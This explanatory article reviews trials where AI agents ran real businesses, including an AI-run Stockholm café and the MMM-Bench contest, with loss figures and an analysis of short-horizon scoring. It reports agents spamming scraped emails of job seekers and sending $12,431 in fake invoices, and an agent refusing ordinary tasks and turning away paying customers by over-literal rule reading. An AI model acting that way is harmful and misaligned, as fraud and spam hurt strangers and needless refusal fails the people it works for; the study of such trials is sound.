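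Andon Labs signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent called Mona a budget and full authority over the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports on the café two weeks after Andon handed it over. Two weeks is long enough to show that an agent can open a café and serve people, but it provides much less evidence about whether the agent can run one profitably. An AI café attracts curious visitors and press coverage at first, and a manager can lose money even on busy days by ordering too much.

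### Agents that couldn't find a customer

Agents have done much worse without ready-made customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and $350 in cash and card credit, and had 24 hours to grow it. It made useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

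Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. According to its report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), none had earned anything after 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began sending invoices instead, and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Most of the agents chose to do nothing most of the time, and one stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

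An honest business can rarely win strangers' trust in three days, but a fake invoice might bring in money at once. The recipients would have remembered the company for much longer, but the experiment ended before that could hurt the company's business.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a stricter version of this kind of trial. Three newer models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money.

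In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business began with $1,000, a bank account, a payment system, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the spam and surprise invoices of the earlier trial. Each business also had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

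| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon ranked the models by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on adverts and asked for human help 21 times. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

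Fable 5.2 found real demand for funeral programmes printed the same day and for reports that builders need for energy permits. Faisal says that all the sales came through Google adverts, and that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

That difference is almost enough to explain Fable's losses. Its five businesses earned $698 and cost about $1,711. At a 4% purchase rate, the same adverts would have brought in about $1,642, and the average loss would have been $14 instead of $203, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Fable would then have beaten Astra easily. Better web pages or better-aimed adverts might close the gap, and an agent can test both within days.

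These losses exclude the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on their businesses. If the ratio at Andon was similar, the true losses were several times larger.

The ranking is also uncertain because each model ran only five businesses. The gap between Astra and Fable is only about 1.3 standard errors, and one expensive funeral programme business accounts for half of Fable's total loss. The trial started on 30 November, when people buy Christmas gifts, so a trial in March might give different results.

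Simulated profits do little to predict these results. An earlier version of Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in Vending-Bench 2, where customers come to the machine, but the newer version sold nothing on a real website that nobody visited.

### Why a short test favours doing nothing

Most businesses spend money before they earn any, so a test that ends after three days counts the spending and misses most of the income. Suppose a business costs $150 to set up and $40 a day to advertise. It earns nothing in its first week and $70 a day after that, so it breaks even after about three weeks. A second business has the same costs but never sells anything:

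| Choice | Profit after 3 days | Profit after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Start the good business | −$270 | +$2,060 |
| Start the hopeless business | −$270 | −$3,750 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

After three days, the two businesses look identical, and both look worse than doing nothing. This is the factory manager's mistake from the maintenance example, but here it is built into the scoring rule, so it affects everyone. If developers trained an agent on profits after 77 hours, it would learn to spend as little as possible, even in markets where early spending leads to higher profits later.

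Andon said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That was a good calculation for a 77-hour contest. But Andon also thought Astra had based it more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). An agent that assumes every business will fail gets the same score as one that has studied the market and found nothing worth selling, but only the second would recognise a good opportunity.

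Fable's permit reports lost $134 on four sales. They might have become profitable within a month or kept losing money. Running each business for 90 days would show which, but every round of results would take 28 times as long.
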